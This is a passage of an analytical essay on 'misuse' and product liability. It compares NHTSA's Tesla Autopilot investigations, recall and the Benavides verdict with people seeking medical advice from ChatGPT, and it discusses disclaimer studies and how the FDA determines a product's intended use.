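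Companies cannot use their terms to exclude or limit liability under the directive, so the clauses OpenAI cited against Adam would not bar a claim. A court can still reduce or refuse compensation because of the injured person's own fault. Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, so OpenAI could still make most of its argument about causation. However, courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

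The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to create one. Their bill would classify AI systems as products and allow people to sue developers in federal court over defective design and inadequate warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that waive users' rights.

Under the bill's misuse clause, a deployer could be liable as a developer would be if it caused the harm by substantially modifying a system or intentionally misusing it contrary to its intended use. Because the misuse must be intentional, the clause should protect an employer whose staff unknowingly use a tool outside its purpose. It is less clear whether a bank would be liable if it knowingly used a marketing model for legal questions but meant no harm, because "intentionally" could refer to the departure from the intended use or to the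 harm. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors would need to reintroduce it.

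## Tesla Autopilot and drivers who trusted it too far

For about ten years, Tesla has defended Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, with an argument like OpenAI's misuse defence, and both a federal regulator and a jury have had to respond to it. The evidence is better than in the chatbot cases because a Tesla records when the driver last braked and whether the driver's hands were on the wheel.

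### What a Level 2 system leaves to the driver

Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5 on a scale published by SAE International, a standards body. A Level 1 system controls either speed or steering. A Level 2 system controls both at once, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and take over whenever necessary. The system monitors the road itself only at Level 3 and above.

Autopilot is a Level 2 system with two parts. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows down for vehicles ahead, and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the driver as the operator of the vehicle, who must keep hands on the wheel at all times, stay attentive and intervene as needed.

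An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a maker designs an automated system to work, such as road type, weather and speed. Tesla designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which have entry and exit ramps and no crossroads. Its owner's manual for the 2016 Model S warned against using Autosteer on city streets, in construction zones, or where there might be cyclists or pedestrians. An operational design domain resembles an intended purpose but is more concrete, and a car with a map can check part of it.

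A driver can depart from Tesla's instructions by not paying attention, even on a suitable highway. Parasuraman and Riley call this kind of over-reliance misuse. A driver can also depart from the instructions by using Autosteer on a road with crossroads, even while watching the road carefully. Many of the worst crashes involved both. The drivers almost never meant any harm, but someone who reads a phone at 70 miles per hour bears some blame.

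### One crash, two federal agencies

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls of unsafe vehicles, investigated. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) estimated that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds before the crash. The Tesla's driver did not brake or steer. His last recorded action, less than two minutes before the crash, was to raise the cruising speed to 74 miles per hour.

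NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect. The car's automatic emergency braking had not reacted to the truck, but Tesla had designed it to prevent rear-end collisions. None of the companies NHTSA surveyed had designed theirs to brake for crossing vehicles.

NHTSA also ordered Tesla to explain which kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had expected that drivers might stop paying attention, fall asleep, or use Autopilot in the wrong places. Their main safeguard was a sensor that detected small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected no hands for a while, the car showed a visual alert, chimed 15 seconds later, chimed more loudly 10 seconds after that, and began to slow down after another 5 seconds. From September 2016, a driver who didn't respond adequately also lost Autopilot for the rest of the drive. NHTSA concluded that these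 measures appeared to deal with any unreasonable risk from misuse.

The agency already accepted that misuse can reveal a defect. It cited a 1975 appeals court decision under which reasonably foreseeable abuse by owners may amount to a safety defect, and wrote that makers must "design with the inattentive driver in mind". It called distractions of more than seven seconds uncommon but foreseeable. It also noted, without objecting, that Autopilot would work on any type of road.

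Tesla's crash data probably helped. NHTSA calculated that the rate of crashes with airbag deployment fell by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer. But the calculation covered all the miles the cars travelled, whether or not Autopilot was on, so it is weak evidence about crash rates when drivers used it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, was more critical of Tesla. In September 2017 it attributed the Williston crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's over-reliance on automation. It also found that Tesla's design had contributed, because Autopilot let the Tesla driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that went against the company's guidance. The NTSB recommended that makers of Level 2 systems limit their use to the conditions they were designed for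 and find better ways to sense whether a driver is paying attention.

A very similar crash killed another Tesla driver in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, and the NTSB repeated its advice. Tesla replied that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where to use them. This fairly describes how Level 2 divides the work, but it also means that only the driver's judgement keeps Autopilot within the conditions Tesla designed it for, and a driver's judgement had already failed in the Williston crash.

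### From "no defect identified" to "foreseeable misuse"

NHTSA opened another investigation in August 2021, after a series of Teslas on Autopilot had struck emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier accidents. In June 2022 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage. The agency's clearest statement about the misuse label is in the notice, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), where it wrote that a driver's misuse of a vehicle "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly if the behaviour is foreseeable given the system's design.

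By then NHTSA had examined 16 collisions with emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, all on controlled-access highways. In the cases with video, the scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven collisions with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Yet all eleven cars had detected hands on the wheel, and nine had given no attention alert until the last minute before impact. These drivers were using Autopilot where Tesla intended and passing Tesla's test of attention, so their only misuse was to look away, which the test could not detect.

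The notice also covers a wider group of 106 crashes. In about half, the main factor was that the driver did not respond adequately to the road. In about a quarter, it was the use of Autopilot in conditions that Tesla's manual warned about, such as rain, ice or roads with crossings.

NHTSA finished its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives a breakdown of the crashes.

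| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost its grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver cancelled Autosteer without meaning to | 111 | 0 |
| Excluded: another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Excluded: NHTSA could not tell what happened | 131 | 4 |
| Excluded: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
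| Excluded: the car was using Full Self-Driving Beta, a separate Tesla system | 75 | 1 |
| Excluded: other | 37 | 0 |
| **Total** | **956** | **29** |

The top three rows make up the 467 crashes that NHTSA sorted into categories. The 13 fatal ones killed 14 people. NHTSA's closing report, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), describes them as "at least" 13 crashes in which foreseeable misuse played an apparent role. "At least" makes sense because four other fatal crashes were among those the agency could not explain.

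For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. The driver would have had five seconds or more in 59 of these crashes, and over ten seconds in 19 of those 59. A car at 70 miles per hour covers about 155 metres in five seconds, which is usually enough to stop. Yet in 82 percent of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's reaction, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

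These figures show that inattention was common in the crashes, but not that Autopilot made drivers crash more often, since people also look at their phones in ordinary cars. NHTSA acknowledged that it did not know the crash rate, partly because Tesla receives automatic reports mainly when an airbag or similar device goes off. Airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. The agency relied instead on how the crashes happened and on how Tesla's system compared with those of other makers.

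In that comparison, NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a weak check on driver attention with a system that did much of the driving. In the other systems it tested, lane-keeping paused when the driver adjusted the steering and then resumed. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering, then switched Autosteer off and left the cruise control on. This explains the 111 crashes in the third row of the table. Of the 55 that NHTSA studied most closely, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer. Those drivers may also have been inattentive, but Tesla tells drivers to be ready to turn the wheel. Standards engineers would call cancelling Autosteer in this way a use error.

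In 2017, NHTSA treated complaints about the name "Autopilot" as outside its investigation, but in 2024 it wrote that the name suggests drivers are not in control. It added that other carmakers generally use words such as "assist" or "team".

The agency concluded that the gap between what drivers expected and what the system could do "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". It had accepted in 2017 that foreseeable misuse can point to a defect, so its legal principle had hardly changed. But in 2024 it judged the safeguards by whether drivers actually stayed attentive, whereas in 2017 it had credited Tesla with considering misuse and acting to address it. It also had far more evidence. The earlier investigation covered 43,781 cars and began with a single death, while the later one covered more than two million cars and hundreds of crashes, many with logs and video.

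### The 2023 recall

Tesla had announced a recall on 12 December 2023, before NHTSA published these conclusions. It covered 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every Tesla in the United States with Autosteer. Tesla stated that the prominence and scope of its controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It also said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation.

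Tesla and NHTSA both use the word "misuse" in their titles for the recall, but in slightly different ways. Tesla's notice to owners is titled *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, which would lead readers to see the driver's behaviour as the problem. Readers would instead blame the controls if they saw the subject line in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse".

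Tesla sent the remedy to the cars as a software update over the internet. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to the company, divides it into five parts. On two models, Tesla made the alerts larger and moved them closer to the driver's line of sight. It tightened the monitoring just after a driver switches Autopilot on and as the car approaches traffic lights or stop signs off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignore alerts lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added an optional setting that cancels the cruise control along with Autosteer when the driver turns the wheel, so that the car slows noticeably and the driver realises the steering assistance is off.

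None of this prevents drivers from using Autopilot on roads with crossings. NHTSA had listed off-highway use among the problems the recall should address, and Tesla responded with closer monitoring.

On the day it closed its investigation, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) refers to 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency found no difference between when the warnings began before the update and after it. The setting meant to prevent confusion about cancelled steering was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies automated driving, told Transport Topics that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy" (*NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla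 on Autopilot Fix*).

The 20 crashes do not prove that the remedy failed. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same types in roughly the year to August 2023, so 20 in about four and a half months could be an improvement. But the count was preliminary and not every car received the update at once, so the two figures aren't comparable. NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage driven with and without the remedy, which would allow a better comparison. By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 cars, or nearly 99 percent, had the update. The agency had apparently not published a conclusion by early December 2026.

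### Warnings, monitoring and location limits

Tesla at first relied heavily on warnings. It put one in the manual and another in an agreement that drivers had to accept before first using Autosteer, and it showed a reminder on the screen at every activation. Safety engineers rank warnings last among remedies, and a driver who believes all of Tesla's warnings can still stop paying attention after 40 minutes without having to intervene.

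Monitoring can catch a driver's lapse when it happens if it measures attention. Tesla's wheel sensor detected hands on the wheel, but in 37 of the 43 crashes for which NHTSA had detailed logs in 2022, the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is a better test of attention, although drivers can cover it and may do so if it gives too many false alarms.

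A location limit, or geofence, uses a map to stop drivers from switching the system on outside suitable roads. It doesn't depend on the driver's attention or goodwill, and it would probably have kept Autopilot off at Williston and Delray Beach, where trucks were crossing the highway. It would not have prevented the 16 collisions with emergency and maintenance vehicles, which all happened on suitable roads, and a map can't detect ice. If a driver-assistance system makes careful drivers safer, a strict geofence also removes that benefit on roads outside the limit, which is the best argument for Tesla's policy of leaving the choice to the driver.

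The measures therefore work best together, and at least one carmaker combined them early. In 2017, General Motors launched Super Cruise, which worked only on mapped, divided highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home from his office in a 2019 Model S with Autopilot on. On a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, the car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

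McGee had departed from Tesla's instructions in both ways, since he was not watching the road and the road had a junction. Off the highway, Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour. In a ruling before the trial, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) found that he had pressed the accelerator to go faster, which temporarily suspended that limit but left some Autopilot functions on. The two sides disagreed about which ones, particularly whether the car could still brake for an obstacle. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a summary for law students, reports that the system had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians.

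Benavides's family and Angulo settled with McGee and took Tesla to trial in Miami in July 2025. They argued that the car was defective because it lacked a geofence, camera monitoring of the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake.

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash, because it had told him to watch the road and he overrode the system with his foot while looking for his phone. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which a coalition of business groups filed in support of Tesla's appeal, argues that the features the plaintiffs wanted were not standard in 2019, that ordinary buyers did not expect them, and that no car on sale that year would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for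 hazards outside the lane could also make a car stop for threats that do not exist and cause a collision behind it. It also argues that Tesla did not have to warn drivers about the danger of driving without looking, because everyone knows about it.

Some of this is persuasive. A driver with his foot on the accelerator and his eyes on the floor could have caused the same crash in a car with no automation, and the argument about braking identifies a real trade-off. But Super Cruise already had both a geofence and a camera, so both designs were feasible in 2019, even if rare. It is obvious that not looking is dangerous, but much less obvious how pressing the accelerator affects the braking. The main question is whether McGee would have bent down for the phone if Autopilot had been unavailable on that road. If so, a geofence would have made no difference.

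In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It valued the losses at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million under comparative fault. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. USA Today's *Tesla loses bid to overturn $243 million Autopilot crash verdict* reports that she found the evidence more than supported it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August, and there has apparently been no ruling since.

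The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of fault. The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for business interests, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish and that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The second point is weaker than it sounds, since a company can behave badly and still be the lesser cause of a crash. But earlier in 2025 a Florida appeals court had refused to allow a punitive damages claim over the Delray Beach crash, which helps Tesla.

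The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also took Tesla's side, a month after Florida's sued OpenAI. According to 快科技 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, they asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would be about $128 million if it is based on Tesla's own $43 million share of the compensatory damages, or $387 million if it is based on the full $129 million, in which case the punitive award could stand.

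The argument that the driver overrode the system will come up again. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a Model 3 driver in Texas pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Autopilot, before the car hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. A maker could prevent some of these crashes by designing the car to ignore the pedal, but that would create a new hazard when drivers need to accelerate out of danger.

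### How people divide the blame

The Benavides jury gave the driver twice as much of the fault as the maker. Experiments suggest that this tendency to blame the driver more is fairly general. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave participants hypothetical cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car, a main driver and a second one who could override the first. The researchers varied which driver was human and which was a machine, and who made a mistake.

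In some cases the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly intervened, so only the second made a mistake. In others the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene, so both made mistakes. Participants judged how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. When only one driver had made a mistake, they blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine had both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less.

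When a Tesla steers towards a parked fire engine while its driver looks away, both the car and the driver fail. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may underreact to faults in automated cars, so these cars could be poorly regulated if juries set the safety standards. They suggested that federal law might be needed instead.

The Benavides verdict only partly fits their result. The jurors blamed the driver more than Tesla, but they still awarded $200 million in punitive damages against the company. They had heard weeks of evidence about what Tesla could have designed differently, while the participants in the experiments had only a short description of the crash. People who code incidents from news articles are closer to the participants. If they share the tendency to blame the driver, they will record too many of these crashes as driver misuse rather than system failure.

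## People who ask chatbots for medical advice

Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash gets no obvious sign that the question may be outside the product's intended purpose, whereas a driver who switches on Autopilot at a crossroads can see that the road isn't a highway. Few people would think to look for such a sign, because so many now ask chatbots about their health.

### How common health questions have become

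OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reports that more than 5 percent of all ChatGPT messages concerned healthcare, which came to billions of messages a week. By the company's own count, one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users, or at least 200 million people, asked about healthcare in a given week, and more than 40 million did so every day. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) reports a slightly broader OpenAI count of more than 230 million people a week, which includes wellness. In an OpenAI survey in the United States, three in five adults said they had used AI tools for their health or healthcare in the past three months.

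These figures cover much more than medical advice, including up to 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance. OpenAI does not report how many people ask what is wrong with them or what they should take for it, which are the questions its terms discourage. If one in 20 of the 200 million asked such questions (a hypothetical share), that would be 10 million people a week. All of them would be misusing ChatGPT under a definition based on the terms alone.

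### What is known about the bromide case

The man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide is probably the best-known person to have come to harm after asking a chatbot for medical advice. According to *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, his bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

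The evidence about ChatGPT's role is much weaker. The man described the exchange only after his doctors had brought his psychosis under control, and they never saw the conversation. Nobody has established whether he mentioned food, whether the reply contained a warning, whether he asked a follow-up question, or whether he had also read about bromide elsewhere.

404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* quotes the doctors as saying that the man made the change "after consultation with ChatGPT". This wording gives the order of events without claiming that the consultation caused the change. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises a New York Post headline about "dangerous ChatGPT advice" for sensationalising a less dramatic journal article. A coder who worked from the headline would record bad advice as an established cause,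 when the case report supports recording it only as a possible one.

In the Tesla crashes, investigators could often check the driver's account against the car's data. A doctor who suspects that a chatbot contributed to an illness has to rely on the patient to provide a record of the conversation, and in this case the patient was psychotic when he arrived.

### Good answers and poor decisions

A chatbot can also fail to help even when it is able to give the right answer. Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised study, released as a preprint in 2025 and later published in Nature Medicine. About 1,300 members of the public worked through written medical scenarios, either with the help of a language model or in a control group. The models did well when given the scenarios directly, but the participants who used them did no better than the control group.

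This result is hard to blame on either side alone. The models could handle the scenarios, and the participants were doing what the researchers had asked, so the failure must have come at least partly from the exchange between them.

A conversation about symptoms can go wrong in several ways. The user may leave out an essential fact, the model may answer without asking for it, or the user may overlook the right suggestion among several. Suppose, using invented figures, that users supply the essential facts in 70 percent of conversations, that the model gives good advice 95 percent of the time when it has those facts, and that users recognise and follow good advice 70 percent of the time. If a good outcome requires all three, it happens in 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.70, or about 47 percent of conversations. A model that always gave good advice when it had the facts would raise this only to 49 percent.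 A model that asked better questions, and got the essential facts 90 percent of the time, would raise it to about 60 percent.

Written scenarios are an imperfect substitute for illness. Someone with real chest pain can report things that a scenario leaves out, but may also be frightened or confused. The study also tested models that are now old, so its results may not hold for newer ones.

The newer evidence mostly concerns models working alone. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) looks at triage, the judgement of how urgently someone needs care. One of its test prompts told the model to pick one lettered option, ranging from monitoring at home to going to the emergency room, even if it would normally ask a question first. On average, five models scored 63.6 percent in a constrained format and 70.1 percent in a more natural one. GPT-5.3 Instant,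 added later, rose from 72.9 to 81.5 percent. Tests that forbid a model to ask questions may therefore understate what it can do. They also leave out the questions that were apparently missing from the bromide conversation.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gave each chatbot 112 single messages, 28 at each of four levels of urgency. In one set of results, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 recognised all 28 emergencies. But they chose the right level for only 42 to 46 percent of all the messages, and on average they appear to have overestimated urgency. GPT-5.4 scored 42.9 percent overall, hardly better than the much older GPT-4o at 42.0 percent. Because the test included only 28 emergencies, the true rate of missed emergencies could be as high as about 12 percent despite the perfect scores.

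Neither of these studies measures what people do after reading the reply, so the main question from the randomised study remains open for current models. Answering it would require another trial with members of the public.

If the exchange leads to harm, a record that allows only one cause will misdescribe it. A person who asks about a headache without mentioning their stiff neck has left out something important, but knowing that a stiff neck matters is part of the medical knowledge they came for. "Use error", the term from medical-device standards, describes this omission better than "misuse". The maker is better able to prevent such omissions, since it can train the model to ask about other symptoms.

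### A more explicit policy and fewer disclaimers

OpenAI made its exclusion of medical advice more explicit in October 2025. Its *Usage Policies* now forbid giving people "tailored advice that requires a license", such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The same list of forbidden uses includes terrorism, weapons development and real-money gambling.

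It isn't clear whom this clause restricts. A start-up that builds a diagnosis service on OpenAI's model, with no doctor involved, is plainly providing medical advice. A mother who asks ChatGPT about her son's fever is seeking advice, and if anyone provides it, OpenAI does. Read literally, the clause would restrict deployers but not most private users, though lawyers who advise companies on AI have generally read it as applying to users too.

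The law firm Baker Donelson points out in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that the tools work as before and people can still ask them for medical advice. It describes OpenAI's policy revisions as essentially an attempt to limit liability by telling users that the output does not replace a professional's advice. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, partly defends this because she thinks people bear some responsibility for understanding that the machine is not their lawyer or doctor. Her view is reasonable for adults who have been clearly told this, but that depends on where and when the company tells them.

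A warning is most useful in the answer itself, but warnings there have nearly disappeared. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, collected 500 medical questions from popular internet searches and put each one three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a reply as having a disclaimer only if it said that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice.

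| Year of release | Replies with a disclaimer | Main detail |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | One model only, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| 2023 | 12.4% | From 6% (Grok Beta) to 16.5% (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash at 57.2%, two Claude models at 7.3% and 2.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% | None from GPT-4.5 or Grok 3 |

The decline in disclaimers on answers to questions looks real, although the starting figure comes from a single model and one Google model accounts for most of the 2024 average. Disclaimers were never evenly spread across topics. In 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7 percent of its answers on mental health but in only 0.3 percent of those on medicines and their interactions, where a mistake can be just as dangerous.

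Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and report that the share of images given disclaimers fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The second figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to between 26 and 69 percent of images, depending on the type, while the other three models from 2025 almost never did. A plain average of the four would be about 10 percent, which is still a decline from 2023 but a smaller one.

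An answer without a disclaimer can still be careful. The researchers did not count a suggestion to see a doctor as a disclaimer, though it may help a worried person more than a reminder that the model is an AI. They also used the models through a programming interface, so they would have missed any notice that a company displays in its app. They could not tell whether companies removed the disclaimers deliberately or lost them as a side effect of training. Models that read images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers, but this correlation fits either explanation.

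Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. Adapting the disclaimer seems more valuable than including one in every answer. People who see the same sentence under every reply will soon stop reading it, much as operators ignore an alarm that is usually false. A specific warning that bromide is poisonous when eaten would have helped the man with the salt substitute more than any number of general disclaimers.

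As a result of the two changes, by the end of 2025 a person could find the prohibition in a policy document but was unlikely to see it in a conversation. Sharma and colleagues ran their tests between February and April of that year, and OpenAI published the new clause in October.

### A health product that is not for diagnosis

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate area of ChatGPT for health questions. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) reports that users can upload their medical records and connect Apple Health and other fitness apps, and that the features "formalize how many people already use the chatbot". OpenAI offers ChatGPT Health for understanding test results, preparing for appointments, and exploring healthcare and wellness strategies. But OpenAI also says the product should support medical care, not replace it, and is "not intended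 for diagnosis or treatment".

Fortune reports that Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health AI, told reporters the company had spent about two years laying the groundwork for a health product. OpenAI was therefore already preparing that product when its spokesperson answered questions about the bromide case by pointing to the terms, and when it published the clause on tailored advice. A company can, without hypocrisy, discourage people from relying on a general tool for their health while it builds a more suitable one. But these preparations make it very hard to argue that OpenAI didn't expect health questions.

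OpenAI has built a product for health questions, so it clearly can't call them out of scope in general, and it doesn't try to. If the man who took bromide asked ChatGPT Health today how to cut chloride out of his diet, his question would probably fall within its intended purpose, since diet is an obvious part of a wellness strategy. He would be doing the same thing for the same reason as before, but it would be much harder to call it misuse.

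Excluding diagnosis and treatment is easier to defend in principle. Professionals distinguish explaining what a blood test measures from telling a patient what disease they have, and a maker may sell a product for the first and warn against the second. But in a conversation, explanation leads straight to questions of diagnosis and treatment, since someone who has just learned that their potassium is high will ask why, and then what to do about it. The product also tailors its answers to a person's own records, which is hard to reconcile with a policy against tailored medical advice.

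OpenAI's publicity blurs the distinction further. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* includes the story of Ayrin Santoso, who lives in San Francisco and whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision. The family blamed fatigue. Santoso entered the symptoms into ChatGPT, which warned of a hypertensive crisis and a possible stroke. Her mother measured her blood pressure, went to hospital and later recovered most of her sight. This use is very close to diagnosis, and because OpenAI presents it as a success, the company will have trouble describing other people who enter a relative's symptoms as misusers.

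Using a chatbot for diagnosis is foreseeable even if diagnosis stays outside its intended purpose. A safety engineer would therefore treat this use as foreseeable misuse and design for it, so the exclusion should affect the maker's legal position more than its work.

### How American law infers an intended use

In the United States, the legal position depends largely on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. Software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. If a maker states a different intention to avoid this classification, the FDA does not have to accept the statement.

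The regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for a product's labelling. Evidence of that intent includes their claims and advertising, the product's design, and the circumstances in which they distribute it. The FDA can also consider whether the firm knows that people use the product for a purpose it is neither labelled nor advertised for.

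Under an exception in the regulation, a firm's knowledge that healthcare providers are using its authorised or exempted device in an unapproved way is not enough by itself to give the device a new intended use. This protects the maker of a heart monitor, for example, if doctors find another use for it. Read literally, the exception offers OpenAI little protection, because ChatGPT is not an authorised device and most people who ask it about their symptoms are not healthcare providers.

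Knowing that people ask ChatGPT for medical advice wouldn't necessarily be enough to make it a device. The law firm Sidley's *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations Affect Drug and Medical Device* (2021) notes that knowledge of an unapproved use is relevant under the rule but not sufficient to establish a new intended use. Sidley objects even to this, calling the resulting concept "potentially standardless". A company does have less certainty when it must consider everything it knows about its customers rather than only its advertisements.

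The FDA defends its approach with a long list of court cases in the Federal Register (2021). In one, people sold balloons of laughing gas without labels in the car park at a rock concert, and the court reasoned that buyers could tell what they needed to know from the setting. In others, sellers marked synthetic marijuana "not for human consumption", and courts treated it as a drug anyway. In a 1992 case about surgeons' gloves, the court held that a manufacturer cannot simply say it did not intend to sell a device, because who actually buys the product and how they use it also count. The FDA's main argument is that if only claims mattered, a maker could avoid regulation by leaving them out or by making false ones.

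The argument is good, but the comparison with ChatGPT is imperfect. Someone who buys a balloon of laughing gas at a concert almost certainly wants to inhale it, so the missing label was a pretence. Most ChatGPT messages have nothing to do with healthcare, so OpenAI's disclaimer is believable for the chatbot as a whole, but less so for ChatGPT Health, where nearly every user has a health question.

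In another case, a court held in 1963 that honey was a drug because its seller claimed it cured various diseases. The FDA infers that claims may matter most when a product has no medical effect of its own. A chatbot's words do not act on the body either, so what OpenAI tells the public, including stories like Santoso's, could be particularly important.

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile go further in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*. They argue that OpenAI knows people will use ChatGPT Health to avoid the time and expense of seeing a doctor, that the lack of guardrails against this is an intentional design feature, and that the FDA should therefore treat the product as an unregulated medical device. Their point about knowledge is persuasive, but the one about guardrails seems to apply to too many products. Makers often leave out a restriction because it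 would make the product worse, and one that blocked every question about symptoms would also have blocked Santoso's.

Treating design as evidence also carries a risk. A chatbot that asks about symptoms, checks for signs of an emergency and sends people to hospital looks more like a medical device than one that only gives a quick answer. If a safer design makes regulation more likely, a company wary of regulation has a reason to keep the less safe one.

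OpenAI could also challenge the FDA's approach in court. In a 2000 tobacco case, four dissenting Supreme Court justices rejected the idea that only promotional claims count, and the majority left the question open. The lower courts have mostly sided with the FDA.

### Where the FDA draws the line

In practice, the FDA has left general-purpose chatbots alone. On 6 January 2026 it updated its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports clinical decisions. The law firm Foley & Lardner, in *Digital Health Policy*, reads both documents as showing an intent to relax restrictions on low-risk products. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time, told Fox News that if something is "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google", the agency would not try to "outrun that lion" and shut it down over one inaccurate result (reported in Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). He added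 that it would still guard against major safety concerns.

Makary's test was what companies claim about their products. According to Nixon Peabody's *For 2026, FDA signals shifts in digital health framework* (2026), he said the FDA would hold a company to a different standard if it called its product "medical grade". This test is much narrower than the regulation, which also allows the FDA to consider design and known use. ChatGPT Health appeared the day after the new guidance with a statement that it was not for diagnosis or treatment, so it passed Makary's test. But a commissioner's remarks do not bind the FDA, which could take a stricter view without changing the regulation.

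MedTech Dive reported that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of which used generative AI. The same article describes commercial chatbots as outside the agency's current purview. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told the publication that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", and that companies were choosing functions that don't trigger the rules.

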